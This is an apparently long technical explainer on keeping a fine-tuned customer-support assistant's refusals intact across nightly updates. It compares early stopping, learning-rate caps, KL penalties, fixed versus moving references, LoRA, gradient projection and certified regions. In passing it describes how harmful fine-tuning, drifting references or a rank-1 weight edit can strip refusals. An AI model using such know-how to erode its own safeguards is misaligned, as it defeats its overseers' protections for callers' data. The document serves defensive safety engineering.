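Even with code, some models became less truthful from the start. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, and early stopping avoided this in 11 of them with almost no loss of task performance. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned even 6% of the task.

These results are less secure than they look. The researchers called a checkpoint safe if they found no significant difference, but that does not show that it was safe. Two seeds are too few to show how often each model becomes misaligned. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers, and when GPT-4.1-mini scored a sample of them, the agreement between the two was 0.63, below the conventional minimum of 0.67.

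Early stopping may also hide misalignment without preventing it. When instructions told the early-stopped Qwen3-235B to behave maliciously or referred to insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the copy trained on secure code. Early stopping helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more. When instructed to be evil, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the secure-code copy.

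In this experiment, keeping 93% of the task means keeping 93% of a bad habit, so early stopping, like replay, can't replace screening. The support company also trains every night from the previous night's version, so stopping at step 100 each night still adds up to 36,500 steps in a year. Early stopping limits the total only if the company counts steps from the approved version.

Stopping too soon can also mislead. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long maths solutions. After one pass the model was better at maths but worse at following instructions. After eight passes it followed 68.9% of instructions correctly, compared with 64.2% before training. A company that tested only the early checkpoint would have rejected a model that would have recovered with more training. But the long training also made the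 models more willing to answer harmful requests.

Safety training can go on too long. *Safety Instincts* (2025) used reinforcement learning to strengthen refusals and stopped after 30 steps. Further training hardly improved safety and increased the risk that the models would refuse harmless requests.

### What slow learning costs

A cap slows corrections as much as it slows faults. In the one-parameter model, each step at a learning rate of 0.05 removes 40% of the remaining gap between w and its target of 3, so ten steps remove 99% of it. At 0.005, the same correction takes 113 steps. If the assistant spends a month learning an outdated refund policy, it may need another month to unlearn it. When a fault is serious, the company should restore the approved version, which takes minutes, instead of trying to train the fault away under the cap.

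A very low rate may also fail to teach the new task. In a 2023 experiment with small models on an artificial counting task, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* found that a low rate worked when the model already had a closely related ability, but not when it had only a weakly related one. The support assistant may therefore learn a variation on a familiar product quickly but make no progress on an entirely new one.

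Long training can reduce a model's ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause occurs in simple networks, where some units output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, and no learning rate can make it active again. Most large language models use smoother units, but their parameters can still grow, and then a step of the same length changes the model proportionately less.

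Language models also seem to become more fragile the longer they are trained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that the longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate damaged its general language ability. Lowering the rate reduced the damage, but sometimes at the expense of performance on the new task. This evidence is indirect because nightly updates differ from pretraining, but it suggests that a learning rate that is safe for version 1 may not stay safe after a year of updates.

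### Choosing the rate

Joshi and colleagues describe two ways to choose settings. An engineer can add the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities and choose the settings with the highest total. The engineer can also set the largest acceptable loss in earlier abilities and choose the settings with the greatest gain within that limit. The support company needs a fixed limit because, with a total, a five-point gain in product knowledge would outweigh a four-point rise in disclosures.

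It chooses the rate during the four-week trial:

1. Fix the optimiser, batch size, clipping limit, replay share and number of steps, and write down the test limits.
2. Train copies of version 1 on the same night's data at rates about three times apart, with three random seeds for each.
3. Test several checkpoints from every run, with the check on outgoing replies turned off. Reject a rate if any run breaks a limit at the point where training would end.
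4. Among the remaining rates, find the best gain and choose the lowest rate that comes within two points of it.
5. Train at that rate for 28 nights in a row, and compare the result with version 1 on test attempts that played no part in the choice.

Suppose the trial gives these invented results, with the average gain and the worst of the three runs for disclosures:

| Learning rate, with Adam | New-product questions correct | Disclosures in 2,000 attempts |
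|---|---|---|
| Version 1, no training | 52% | 4 |
| 0.000001 | 55% | 4 |
| 0.000003 | 66% | 6 |
| 0.00001 | 74% | 8 |
| 0.00003 | 75% | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 75% | 41 |

The change plan allows at most ten disclosures, and the two highest learning rates exceed that limit, so the company chooses 0.00001. An engineer who looked only at product questions would have picked a rate three or ten times as high to gain one percentage point on them.

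The long run lasts 28 nights because a small constant pull is hard to see after one night. In the earlier example, a pull of 1% took 20 nights to match the random movement. If the long run fails, the company tries the next lower rate or goes back to the data.

Once the assistant is in service, the company stores the rate and the number of steps where the training process can't change them. An engineer investigates any night when the measured distance is unusually large. At each 90-day approval, the company repeats the trial with the current version. It also teaches the same new material to the current version and to version 1, at the same rate, and compares how many steps they need. If the current version needs many more, the company restarts from version 1 and retrains it on the screened data it has kept, rather than raising the rate, which would also loosen the cap.

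## Limiting the distance from an approved version

A cap on the learning rate makes the support assistant change more slowly, but a year of small steps in one direction can still take it far from version 1. The company can also limit that distance directly. How much protection this gives depends on how the company measures distance and which version it measures from.

### Distance in parameters and in behaviour

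Two changes of equal length in a model's parameters can have very different effects on its behaviour.

Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, a and b, and refuses a request with probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 10a + 0.1b

With a and b both at 0, the model refuses half the time. Raising a by 0.1 raises the refusal rate to 73%, while raising b by 0.1 raises it only to 50.25%. Both changes have the same length, but the first produces a KL divergence almost 10,000 times as large.

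In large models too, a small change to the parameters can greatly change behavior. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six steps, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. At their learning rate of 0.00002, Adam would have moved each parameter by at most about 0.00012. Kim and colleagues had to add random noise more than 30 times as large before refusals disappeared.

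A limit on how far the parameters can move still has the advantage that checking it takes little compute and doesn't depend on which conversations the company thought to test.

### Penalties

The simplest way to keep a model near its approved version is to add a squared-distance penalty to the training error:

loss = task error + (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value in the approved version, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the one-parameter model, the task error is (2w − 6)² and the approved value is 1. With λ = 8, training settles at w = 2, halfway between the approved value and the value that fits the data. The penalty reduces the change in w but sets no maximum, so if the target output were 60 instead of 6, training would settle at 15.5. Projection with a limit of 0.5 would hold w at 1.5 in both cases.

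Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises some parameters more than others:

loss = task error + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to parameter i. In the model with parameters a and b, it is 25 for a and 0.0025 for b, so the penalty for moving a is 10,000 times the penalty for moving b by the same amount.

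Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, relate such a penalty to behaviour. The KL divergence from the approved version is zero at that version and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between parameters, the divergence is therefore about ½ × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)². The approximation gets worse as the changes grow. It also covers only the kinds of conversation used to estimate F, so an estimate from product questions may barely penalise changes to the parameters behind refusals.

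A KL penalty measures behaviour directly. The KL divergence has two directions, and the one that engineers usually penalise is:

KL(new‖approved) = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / approved probability)

The sum runs over all possible outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model then learns to maximise:

score = reward − β × KL(new‖approved)

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the behaviour that maximises this score. Each answer's approved probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This shows how little a weak penalty does. Suppose an assistant discloses account data in 1% of attempts, and that disclosure earns a reward of 1 and refusal earns 0, because screening has failed to remove the attackers' ratings. If training continues until the score is as high as possible, the disclosure rate depends on β:

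| β | Disclosure rate after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% |

Chen and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their experiments. A penalty of that size can stabilise training but can't protect a safeguard if the reward consistently favours breaking it.

### Trust regions and clipping

Trust-region methods limit how far a single update can move the model. Schulman and colleagues introduced the best known, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), in 2015. It solves this problem at each update:

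maximise the average of r × A, subject to average KL(old‖new) ≤ δ

The ratio r is an output's new probability divided by its old one, where "old" means the version just before the update. The advantage A is how much better the output scored than expected. TRPO estimates a suitable step, then shortens it until the average KL divergence on sampled data is no more than δ. This is a hard limit, but it applies only to the average and to each update separately.

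Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, replaces the constraint with a simpler formula:

maximise the average of min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good output from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not. Clipping sets no firm maximum, because steps taken for other examples can still push the probability above 12%, and nothing then pulls it back.

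| Method | What it measures | Usual reference | Hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-distance penalty | Parameters | A version the engineer chooses | No |
| EWC | Parameters, weighted by their effect | The version before the new task | No |
| KL penalty | Behaviour | The version at the start of training | No |
| TRPO | Average behaviour on sampled data | The version before the latest update | Yes, for one update |
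| PPO clipping | Probabilities of sampled outputs | The version that produced the data | No |
| Projection | Usually parameters | A version the engineer chooses | Yes |

### Whether distance predicts forgetting

A limit on distance is useful only if distance is related to harm. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of copies with different settings, some by fine-tuning on supplied answers and some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. Among copies that learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning forgot less.

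To compare explanations, the team built a much smaller test. A simple network first learned to recognise clothing and, to some extent, digits, and then trained only on telling even handwritten digits from odd ones. It answered by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many behaviours could achieve perfect accuracy. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

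The team fitted a curve to each measure of change and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the digits | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on the digits | 0.93 |
| Parameters, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activations, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Parameters, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

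Surprisingly, the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on the old one. The relationship was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which the team attributes to noise in its estimates.

The team also tested whether reducing the divergence would reduce forgetting. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the original network answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. A network that always answers "2" would be fully correct, with a KL(new‖old) of 1.61. A network that answers "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25% of the time, keeping the original ratio between them, would also be fully correct, with a KL of only 0.22. The team calculated the closest fully correct behaviour in this way and fine-tuned the network on labels drawn from it. That network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that what a model learns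 matters more than the training method. Reinforcement learning tends to find close solutions because it reweights answers the model already gives.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured forgetting on the other tasks, on a set of maths problems and on two safety tests. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(old‖new) and forgetting was 0.52. Its square, 0.27, can be compared with Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.71, although the first comes from a straight line and the second from a curve.

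Some of Chen and colleagues' individual results are hard to reconcile with a simple law. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a distance of 3.0 in one run, but only 0.9 points at 34.9 in another. Those runs trained on different tasks, and the arithmetic runs generally had much larger divergences, so pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation. But a larger distance sometimes came with a smaller loss even within one task. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general knowledge, one copy lost 34.6 points at a distance of 39.3, and another lost 28.9 points at 48.4.

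Despite their different headline numbers, both studies attribute reinforcement learning's smaller divergence and reduced forgetting to on-policy data. Reinforcement learning gave the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task for which Chen and colleagues list distances. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in these experiments, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models also forgot much less during fine-tuning when they wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. The support company's two-day-old conversations are therefore probably recent enough to keep some of this benefit.

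In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers trained models of several sizes for safety and then fine-tuned them on school maths, with settings from gentle to aggressive. Safety scores fell as the KL divergence grew, but they fell less in larger models, so a company can't copy its limit from another model. Measuring the distance between outputs may also miss some of what changes inside a model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It also reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together.

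Luo and colleagues object to measuring the divergence on the new task because, they argue, this protects an old task only if the two are similar. They trained models that process images and text on five tasks in succession, with and without a KL penalty on the current task. The 4-billion-parameter model ended with higher average accuracy with the penalty (52.2% against 48.5%), but the penalty gave no consistent gain across three model sizes and always made new tasks harder to learn. The support company faces the same problem if it measures distance on the night's product questions, which hardly resemble attempts to obtain account data.

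### Rare conversations

Measuring on a random sample of all conversations doesn't solve this, because attempts make up only 1 in 1,000. Take an assistant that discloses account data in 1% of attempts, a rounder figure than version 1's 0.2%, and suppose that an update raises the rate to 5%. Counting only whether the assistant discloses, the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is:

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

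Averaged over all conversations, the divergence is about 0.00004 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Even an assistant that disclosed data in every attempt would add only 0.0046 nats to the average, so a company that capped the average at 0.01 nats could lose the safeguard altogether without reaching the cap.

A KL cap does guarantee something when it applies to the right conversations. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event can change:

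|new probability − old probability| ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the company caps the divergence at 0.001 on attempts alone, the disclosure rate can rise by at most √0.0005, or 2.2 percentage points. Because disclosure starts out rare, solving the KL formula directly gives a tighter limit, a maximum disclosure rate of about 1.5%. Getting the same guarantee from an average over all conversations would require a cap of 0.000001, which would block practically all learning. With an average cap of 0.01, the divergence on attempts could be as high as 10, and Pinsker's inequality would then allow any disclosure rate.

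Replies of many tokens dilute the figure again if the company averages over tokens. Luo and colleagues derive a version of the inequality for this case. For a score between 0 and 1 and replies of up to H tokens, the average score can change by at most:

√(H × average KL per token / 2)

Even a divergence of 0.0001 per token gives a bound of 0.1 for 200-token replies, which allows the disclosure rate to rise by up to ten percentage points.

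### Fixed and moving references

These guarantees apply to the distance from a particular reference version. If the company compares each new version only with the previous night's, small changes can add up without limit, as they could with the alarm software's sensitivity.

Suppose the company caps the nightly divergence at 0.001 on attempts to obtain account data, and every update uses the full limit to make disclosure more likely. If the company measures divergence from the previous night's version, the disclosure rate can rise from 1% to about 1.5% on the first night, to 50% in about a month and to 99% in about two months, even though every update passes the check. If it measures from the approved version instead, the rate never exceeds about 1.5%.

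Penalties have the same weakness. With β = 1 and a reward that favours disclosure, the assistant that started at 1% settled at 2.7%. If each night's result becomes the next night's reference, the rate rises to 6.9% after the second night and 60% after the fifth. A penalty one-fifth as strong with a fixed reference would give the same 60%. A moving reference therefore weakens the penalty further each night, even though β stays the same.

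TRPO and PPO measure distance from a recent version to keep each update reliable, so they don't replace a limit on the total distance. *RL Forgets!* shows how small movements might accumulate in practice. Luo and colleagues' method protects the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, and measures their movement from the checkpoint at the end of the previous task. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% on the five tasks at the end with a penalty on the absolute size of each change, but 57.4% with a squared penalty. Squaring makes the penalty on very small changes tiny, and the team suggests that many of these changes added up.

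A fixed reference becomes outdated, however. As the company's products and policies change, the assistant has to move away from version 1 to stay correct, and a KL penalty can hinder this, as it did with the swapped arithmetic signs in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. The company can update the reference at each 90-day approval, after a full set of tests. With the same cap of 0.001, four such updates could raise a 1% disclosure rate to about 3.5%. The company therefore also has to compare the assistant with version 1 at each approval, as the FDA recommends for devices.

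### Tighter limits where the risk is high

A single strong limit protects refusals but slows all learning. Some methods instead apply the strongest limit only to the outputs or examples that matter most for safety.

Qi and colleagues concentrated on the first few tokens of each reply, because refusals seem to depend heavily on them. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two short refusal phrases. An earlier version of the model, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the team forced its replies to begin with an apology and a refusal.

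The team therefore changed the fine-tuning loss for the token at position t to:

−(2/βₜ) × ln σ(βₜ × ln(new probability / approved probability)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The effect is easier to see in the gradient. The new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by:

2 / (1 + (new probability / approved probability)^βₜ)

This weight is 1 when the two probabilities are equal, and it shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it was in the approved version. The team set β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as before, its gradient is reduced to 48% of its size if it is the first token, 2% if it is one of the next four and 89% if it comes later. The constraint is soft because the weight never reaches zero.

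After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. With the constrained loss, the model also learned harmless tasks nearly as well. It scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on summaries, though the gap in school maths was larger, with 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%. The method may suit the support assistant less well, because it protects the opening of a reply and leaves the rest almost unconstrained, and an assistant can greet a caller politely and disclose the account data three sentences later.

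Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of a KL penalty according to the training examples. For each batch, a separate model estimates a risk s between 0 and 1, either from the activations that a request produces or by reading the answers. The loss is:

(1 − β) × task error + β × KL(new‖approved), where β = 0.1 + 0.8 × s

A harmless batch therefore gets a KL weight of 0.1 and trains the model almost normally, while the most dangerous batch gets a weight of 0.9. The reference stays fixed throughout.

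The team fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Without a defence, all five answered about 97% of harmful requests. With the adaptive penalty, they answered between 1.7% and 9.1%. With LISA, a competing method that ties the model to its most recent checkpoint, they answered between 63% and 69%. This is consistent with the argument against moving references, but LISA also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the moving reference caused the higher rate.

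When every example is harmful, the adaptive penalty has little variation to respond to. In a separate test on two of the models, a fixed KL weight of 0.9 gave harmful rates of 6.7% and 9.3%, almost the same as the adaptive penalty's 6.7% and 9.1%. In a more realistic test, 1–9% of the examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary. The models answered 63–95% of harmful requests without a defence and 1–9% with the adaptive penalty, which left them about as useful. Qi and colleagues' constraint was nearly as effective, at 3–12%.

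The adaptive penalty depends on an accurate estimate of risk. After training on harmless maths problems, the five models still answered between 1.0% and 19.0% of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the penalty hardly changed the result (13.3%, compared with 14.0% without it). A batch that looks harmless gets the weakest penalty even if it weakens refusals, so the outliers that Guan and colleagues found would probably get through.

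### Limits for the support assistant

The support company already records whether each caller passed verification, so it can use that record to set the KL penalty instead of estimating risk from the text. For example, β could be 0.05 for product questions and 2 for conversations with unverified callers. In the idealised calculation, with β at 2, a reward of 1 for disclosure would raise version 1's rate from 0.2% to about 0.33%, within the change plan's limit of 0.5%.

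The penalty acts only on conversations in the training data, so its effect on refusals depends mostly on the 200 replayed attempts to obtain account data. If the company trains a LoRA adapter on top of version 1, it can get version 1's probabilities by switching the adapter off, without keeping a second model in memory.

In theory, the company could also guarantee the 0.5% limit with a KL cap, but the cap would have to be about 0.0016 nats per attempt, measured over the whole reply. A new greeting alone can add 0.37 nats, so a cap that tight would rule out almost every update, including those after which the model refuses just as reliably in different words.

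The company therefore keeps the KL divergence as a warning, but replaces the single average in its change plan with separate figures for unverified callers and for each of the four topics. Each figure has its own threshold from the four-week trial. The company measures the figure for unverified callers on the 2,000 attempts it already runs every night. If that figure jumps while the number of disclosures stays the same, an engineer reads some of the replies to check whether the assistant has only changed its wording or has started to give callers hints about how to pass verification.

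## Restricting which parameters and directions may change

The KL penalty discourages the support assistant from moving away from version 1, and the thresholds warn the company when it does, but neither rules out any particular change. The company can rule out specific changes before training starts. The coarsest way is to freeze whole layers of the model. Finer methods leave more room for learning, but the company has to know more about how the model produces the behaviour it wants to protect.

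### Freezing layers

Language models often have several dozen layers, and an engineer can freeze a layer by leaving its parameters out of every update. This requires no extra computation. If the company freezes the first 16 of 32 layers, any given text produces exactly the same activations at layer 16 as it did in version 1, whatever the assistant has learned since.

The later layers can still use those activations quite differently. Take a model with two layers of one parameter each, which refuses whenever its output is positive:

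output = v × w × input

With w = 2 and v = 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 2 and the model refuses. If the engineer freezes w and training changes v to −1, the output becomes −2 and the model complies, even though half of its parameters have not changed.

Freezing could work better if engineers knew which weights matter for refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. But training other weights may also damage safety behaviour. In the two-layer model, deleting w would stop the refusals, and so would training v.

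### What LoRA restricts

LoRA restricts the form of the change. The parameters of a layer form a matrix W, and LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Removing the product BA restores the approved layer exactly.

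At rank 8, the adapter can change the layer's output in at most eight directions. It can choose any eight, and nothing limits how far it moves the output along them. A single direction may be enough to remove a behaviour. Suppose the model refuses when a layer's output points strongly in the direction u, a list of numbers with length 1. The following change has rank 1, and it removes that direction from the layer's output for every input:

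new W = W − u × (uᵀ × W)

Even the smallest possible adapter could therefore erase these refusals.

Springer and colleagues compared LoRA with training all parameters. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and gave each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 and Qwen3-1.7B 1.24.

| Training data | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all parameters | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all parameters |
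|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 school maths problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by their gradients | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

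LoRA protected Llama well when it was trained on the harmless data, even on the selected Alpaca examples. On risky financial advice and openly harmful examples, LoRA did more damage than training every parameter. For Qwen, it was worse than training every parameter on four of the seven datasets. The comparison may partly reflect the training settings, because engineers usually train LoRA adapters at higher learning rates. Either way, the company can't treat LoRA as a safeguard, though it makes changes easy to store and undo.

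### Projecting out protected directions

A finer restriction removes only the part of a training step that affects a protected behaviour. If u is the protected direction, with length 1, and g is the gradient, the projected gradient is:

g′ = g − (g · u) × u

The dot product g · u multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then g · u = 3 and g′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4), so the step no longer moves the model along the protected direction.

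Projecting the gradient slows learning. For small steps, the training error falls by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient used. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full gradient lowers the error by about 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, and the projected gradient lowers it by about 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, which is 36% less.

To find u, engineers can compute the gradient of the error on protected examples, such as the replayed attempts to obtain account data, and scale it to length 1. To protect several directions, they first make them perpendicular to one another, then subtract the part along each one. For a LoRA adapter with 20 million parameters, ten directions contain 200 million numbers, which take up about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The subtraction is quick. Recomputing the directions at every step takes more computation, and roughly doubles the gradient work if the protected batch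 is as large as the training batch.

The optimiser can undo the projection. Suppose the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step removes the size of each parameter's gradient and keeps only its sign, so the step goes along (1, −1). This is no longer perpendicular to the protected direction, since their dot product is −0.2. As with clipping, engineers therefore have to apply the projection to the step the optimiser produces, not to the gradient.

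### Why a safe direction may not stay safe

The projection relies on a measurement at one point, and the protected direction can change as soon as the model moves. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the error on the protected behaviour is:

protected error = x + 5y²

At (0, 0), the gradient of the protected error is (1, 0), so only x seems to matter. Removing the x component from a training gradient of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and a learning rate of 0.1 then moves the parameters from (0, 0) to (0, −0.4). The protected error rises from 0 to 5 × (−0.4)² = 0.8, even though the step was exactly perpendicular to the protected direction.

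The full step would have gone to (−0.3, −0.4) and raised the error by only 0.5, because the part that the projection removed would have lowered the error. Engineers can keep such helpful parts by projecting only when a step would move the wrong way along the protected direction. The error would still rise by 0.5 because of the curvature, the 5y² term.

Recomputing the direction before the second step keeps the protected error lower. At (0, −0.4), the gradient of the protected error is (1, −4). If the training gradient is still (3, 4), a second step with the old direction leads to (0, −0.8), where the protected error is 3.2. With the new direction, it leads to about (−0.38, −0.49), where the error is 0.84.

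Springer and colleagues base a broader argument on curvature. In a model with billions of parameters, a random change hardly touches any small set of protected directions. With 7 billion parameters and 1,000 protected directions, the expected share of its squared length in those directions is one in 7 million. Unrelated training should therefore be safe, yet it often weakens refusals. They attribute this to three conditions:

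1. Safety behaviour is highly sensitive to a small number of directions.
2. The training gradient starts out almost perpendicular to them.
3. The curvature of the training error bends the model's path towards them.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, with a training error of y + xy and a protected error of x². At (0, 0), the training gradient is (0, 1), so the first step changes only y. But the gradient for x equals y, so once y is negative, training raises x. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, then early in training y is about −t and x is about t²/2. The protected error is therefore about t⁴/4, so a company that tested only after a short run would see almost no damage. The error is 0.000025 at t = 0.1 and 0.0004, 16 times as much, at t = 0.2.

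Springer and colleagues prove that under their conditions the protected error grows at least this fast early in training. They conclude that the damage is inevitable and that existing projection methods protect only temporarily. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which covers only training without projection. In the example, removing the x component from every update would hold x at 0 and prevent the drift. A fixed projection fails because new directions become sensitive as the model's parameters change, and the paper recommends tracking how the sensitive directions change.

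The experiments also did not test the main mechanism, because measuring how strongly the training error bends the path would have taken too much computation. The team instead calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the final change in the weights lies in directions that matter for safe answers. When all parameters were trainable, the score generally separated the more damaging datasets from the harmless ones, though it missed the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, so it would be a poor warning sign for the support company.

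### Protecting refusals inside the model

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds its directions without any safety examples. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the safety-trained version, which shows how safety training changed the layer. If a finished LoRA update points too far away from the space this difference spans, Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection onto that space. This keeps the part of the update that lies within the space, whereas the formula for g′ removes the part that lies along a protected direction.

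The method needs no further training, but it needs both sets of weights. A company that builds on an open model can often download both. The company would still have to test the assistant again, because the correction changes a model that has finished learning.

RefusalGuard works on activations. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the whole model and train small edits to its activations h at selected layers. Before training, they find a few directions in the activations that are associated with refusals. They then add a penalty for edits along those directions:

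loss = task error + λ × (length of the edit along the refusal directions)²

If the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and an edit adds (0.3, 0.4) to the activations, the penalty is λ × 0.3² = λ × 0.09, because it counts only the component along the refusal direction. Unlike preventive steering, these edits stay in the model after training.

To test the method, they fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples and then gave the models three sets of harmful requests. They compared the method with ordinary LoRA and with two other defences that work on activations. Circuit Breaker diverts the activations that lead to harmful answers, and RepBend pushes harmful and harmless activations further apart. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ranges across the three sets.

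| Method | Successful attacks | Answers with the highest harm ratings | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69–75% | 65.5–69% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 21.5–27% | 32.5–36% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 10.5–14.5% | 26.5–29% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0% | 21–33% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard almost completely preserved the model's refusals, as measured by the rate of successful attacks, but the model scored nine percentage points lower in maths than it did with LoRA. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, with 1.3–3.0% of attacks succeeding and a maths score about ten points lower.

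On one set of requests, attacks on the protected Llama model succeeded only 2% of the time, yet 33% of its answers received the highest ratings for harm, compared with 26.5% for RepBend. The 2% and 33% figures are hard to reconcile, though the two measures may define a harmful answer differently. A company should read the answers before accepting the 2% figure.

The penalty is also soft, and it covers only the activations that occur in the training data. On an unfamiliar request, the same edit may change activations more along the refusal directions. An engineer could make the limit exact at each edited layer by allowing edits only in directions perpendicular to the refusal directions, but later layers could still turn a permitted edit into a weaker refusal, as v did in the two-layer model.

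### Proving that a whole region is safe

Projection onto a perpendicular direction protects the model reliably only near the point where engineers measured that direction. A certified region covers a wider range of parameter values, and engineers have proved that every setting in it passes a stated test.

Take a model with weights (1, 0.5) that multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds the results. For the input (2, 1), its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The test requires a score of at least 1, and each weight may move by up to 0.5. Both inputs are positive, so the lowest score occurs when both weights are as low as allowed, at (0.5, 0):

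2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1

The model narrowly passes. One calculation covers every combination of a first weight between 0.5 and 1.5 and a second weight between 0 and 1.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this calculation to neural networks. Their regions are boxes, which set a lowest and highest value for each parameter. For every test example, they calculate the range of each possible value after the first layer, use those ranges to calculate the ranges after the next layer, and continue to the output. If the worst possible outputs still pass often enough, the whole box passes. Checking a box takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

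The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose a network computes a value a between 0 and 1, and a later layer subtracts a from itself. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers, so the method may reject a box in which every setting would pass.

### Enlarging the region

A box that contains only the current parameters is certainly safe, but the model couldn't learn anything inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest box that passes, by maximising:

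size of the box + λ × (permitted error − worst possible error in the box)

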